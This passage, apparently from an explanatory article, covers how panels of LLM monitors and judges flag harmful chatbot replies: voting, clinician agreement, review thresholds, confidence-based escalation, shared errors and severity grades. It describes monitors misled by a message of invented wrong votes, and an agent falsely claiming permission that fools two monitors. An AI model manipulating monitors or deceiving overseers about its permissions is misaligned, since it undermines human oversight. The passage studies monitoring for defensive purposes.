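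The majority vote became useless when each model first read a message in which six invented colleagues gave the wrong answer. The average model then wrongly flagged 87.5% of the harmless items, and the majority vote flagged all of them, including a question about how to gut a fish. These models are small and fairly old, and real monitors would rarely see such one-sided messages. Still, a developer can easily avoid the problem by collecting each monitor's vote before showing it the other votes.

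### Two tests of judges in medicine

Pooling LLM judges did not clearly improve their agreement with clinicians in Afrasyab's study. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the chatbots' replies. One considered 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%. The four LLM judges were mostly more lenient, with rates from 66% to 84%.

| Who decides that a reply is appropriate | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
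|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Requiring all four judges to approve a reply did better than accepting a two-two tie. Under this rule, the panel flags a reply if any judge objects, which partly offsets the judges' leniency. Measured against the stricter clinician, the rule cut wrong approvals from 16 to 8 and raised wrong flags from 1 to 3, so total errors fell from 17 to 11. Against the more lenient clinician, wrong approvals fell from 9 to 5 but wrong flags rose from 3 to 9, so total errors rose from 12 to 14.

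Afrasyab calls this comparison exploratory, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The result is also weak evidence about rare harms, because the clinicians objected to between 30% and 48% of these replies, which left few good replies to flag by mistake. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, flagging every conversation that draws an objection roughly triples the false alarms.

A vote can still help when nobody knows which judge is best. In the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues, the three judges had an average kappa of 0.66 with the human labels. Their majority vote reached 0.74, close to the best judge's 0.75, but the researchers needed human labels to identify the best judge. A developer who already has such labels may do better running only that judge and spending the savings on human review.

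### Which cases to send to people

The number of flags a conversation receives is a useful guide to whether people should read it. The table shows the three independent monitors from the voting example.

| Flags | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 384 | 297 | 56% |
| 1 | 96 | 29,374 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 8 | 969,329 | 0.001% |

A team with time for 1,200 reviews could read every conversation with at least two flags and find 896 of the 1,000 harms. Reading every conversation with exactly one flag would take another 29,470 reviews and add only 96 harms. If the monitors were correlated, the number of flags would separate harmful conversations from harmless ones less clearly.

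If a monitor gives scores, the team should set the threshold so that it flags only as many conversations as they can review. A team that can read 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations should choose the score that 0.2% of conversations exceed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests thresholds that cap the rate of false alarms. Every monitor stayed within the cap on two datasets of harmful conversations, but the share of harm the monitors detected varied greatly.

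Severe harms should have a lower threshold for review than mild ones. A 5% chance that a chatbot told someone to stop taking insulin deserves a review before a 60% chance that it was rude.

Selective methods let a judge decide only the cases it is confident about. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the confidence threshold in three steps:

1. People label a sample of cases, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each.
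2. Starting with a very high threshold, the developer counts how many of the confident verdicts differ from the human labels. From this count, the developer calculates an upper confidence limit for the judge's error rate.
3. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the maximum acceptable error rate.

Suppose the maximum error rate is 10%. If 4 of 100 confident verdicts are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at 90% confidence is about 8%, so the threshold passes. If 6 are wrong, the upper limit is just over 10%, so the threshold fails even though the observed error rate is 6%.

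In this example, the method guarantees with 90% confidence that at least 90% of the verdicts the judge accepts will match the majority of human raters. Jung and colleagues tested this target on comparisons of summaries, using 500 labelled cases and having cheaper models pass uncertain cases to GPT-4. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and decided 55.7% of cases on average. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to decide every case.

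Later methods change how many cases the judge decides or what it can return. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods at the same error limit. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds on average over many labelled samples, not with a stated confidence for the developer's own sample. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a judge that returns a shortlist likely to contain the right answer and escalates if it can't certify a single choice. For severity grades, a shortlist such as "3 or 4" might be more useful than no verdict.

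These guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones, so they can fail after a change in the chatbot or its users. They also provide little assurance about rare harms. In the running example, a judge that calls every conversation harmless is right 99.9% of the time, so it would satisfy a 99% guarantee without catching any harms.

A developer should instead limit the share of harmful cases that the judge confidently clears. Estimating this share requires a labelled sample with enough harmful cases. If the judge confidently clears 4 of 100 harmful cases, the same calculation puts the upper limit on the share at about 8%.

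### Checking cases on which monitors agree

People who review only disputed cases will never find the errors that all the monitors share. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician objected to 8 of them and the more lenient one to 5. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of undisputed cases, mixed in with the disputed ones and with the votes hidden, so that the monitors' agreement doesn't influence them.

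A small sample is enough to check unanimous flags. If 9% of them are wrong, as in Kohli's panel, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one error. Unanimous decisions not to flag need a far larger sample, because missed harms are rare among them.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. A developer could similarly ask two monitors, in separate questions, whether an agent had permission for an action and whether it lacked permission.

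But this test finds only contradictions. Two monitors that both accept an agent's false claim to have permission will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and pass. There are therefore at least as many shared errors as contradictions.

### Acting on severity grades

Developers can reasonably use the highest grade to set how quickly someone reviews a case. An unnecessary review takes a few minutes, while ignoring a life-threatening reply could lead to a death. The monitor with the highest grade may also be the only one that detected the crucial message. But the highest grade should trigger only steps that the developer can reverse, such as an urgent review or a temporary block. The developer should close a user's account only after a person has confirmed the grade.

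The highest grade is a poor choice for statistics because it tends to rise with the number of monitors. Suppose the correct grade is 2, and each monitor independently has a 10% chance of grading too high and a 10% chance of grading too low. The highest of three grades is too high 27% of the time, and the highest of nine is too high 61% of the time, so a company that added six monitors would seem to have a more dangerous chatbot even if the chatbot hadn't changed. The median of three grades is too high only 2.8% of the time.

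The median also suits ordered scales, because it doesn't assume that the steps between grades are equal. With three raters, it equals the majority grade whenever at least two agree. In the VERA-MH study, at least two of the three clinicians chose the same category in all but one of 450 ratings. Bentley and colleagues used the psychologist's rating for the exception.

However, medians and averages both hide wide splits, so published statistics should also include how often grades differed by two or more steps.

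### From three grades to one record

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood thinner for a few days before a tooth extraction. The chatbot replies that this is usually fine. Three monitors grade the reply's potential harm from 1 (mild) to 4 (life-threatening). Monitor A gives it a 2, monitor B a 4 and monitor C a 1.

The grade of 4 triggers an urgent review. A nurse reads the whole conversation and finds that the woman mentioned a mechanical heart valve ten messages earlier. A dangerous clot could form on the valve if she stops taking the drug. The company immediately sends her a message that corrects the advice and tells her to call her clinic before skipping a dose.

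The developer then looks for the source of the disagreement. Each monitor's grade changes by at most one step over five reruns, so random variation can't explain the gap between 1 and 4. The three monitors also give similar average grades on a shared set of test cases, so none is generally stricter than the others.

But only monitor B had received the whole conversation. When the other two receive it, A raises its grade to 3 and C to 4. Two clinicians also split between 3 and 4, because it's unclear from the rubric whether to grade the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one. The developer rewrites the rubric so that graders use the worst plausible outcome, and gives every monitor the full conversation from then on.

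| Field | Database entry |
|---|---|
| First grades | A: 2, B: 4, C: 1 |
| Grades with the full conversation | A: 3, B: 4, C: 4 |
| Clinicians' grades | 3 and 4 |
| Sources of disagreement | Missing context, unclear rubric |
| Grade for the urgent response | 4 (highest first grade) |
| Grade for statistics | 2 (median first grade) |
| Actual harm | Unknown |
| Action | Correction sent to the user, rubric rewritten, full conversation given to all monitors |

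The statistics use the median of the first grades, even though both clinicians consider it too low. Only disputed cases get a second round of grading, so using their new grades would make them incomparable with the rest. To correct the statistics, the developer can compare first grades with clinicians' grades in a random sample of all conversations.
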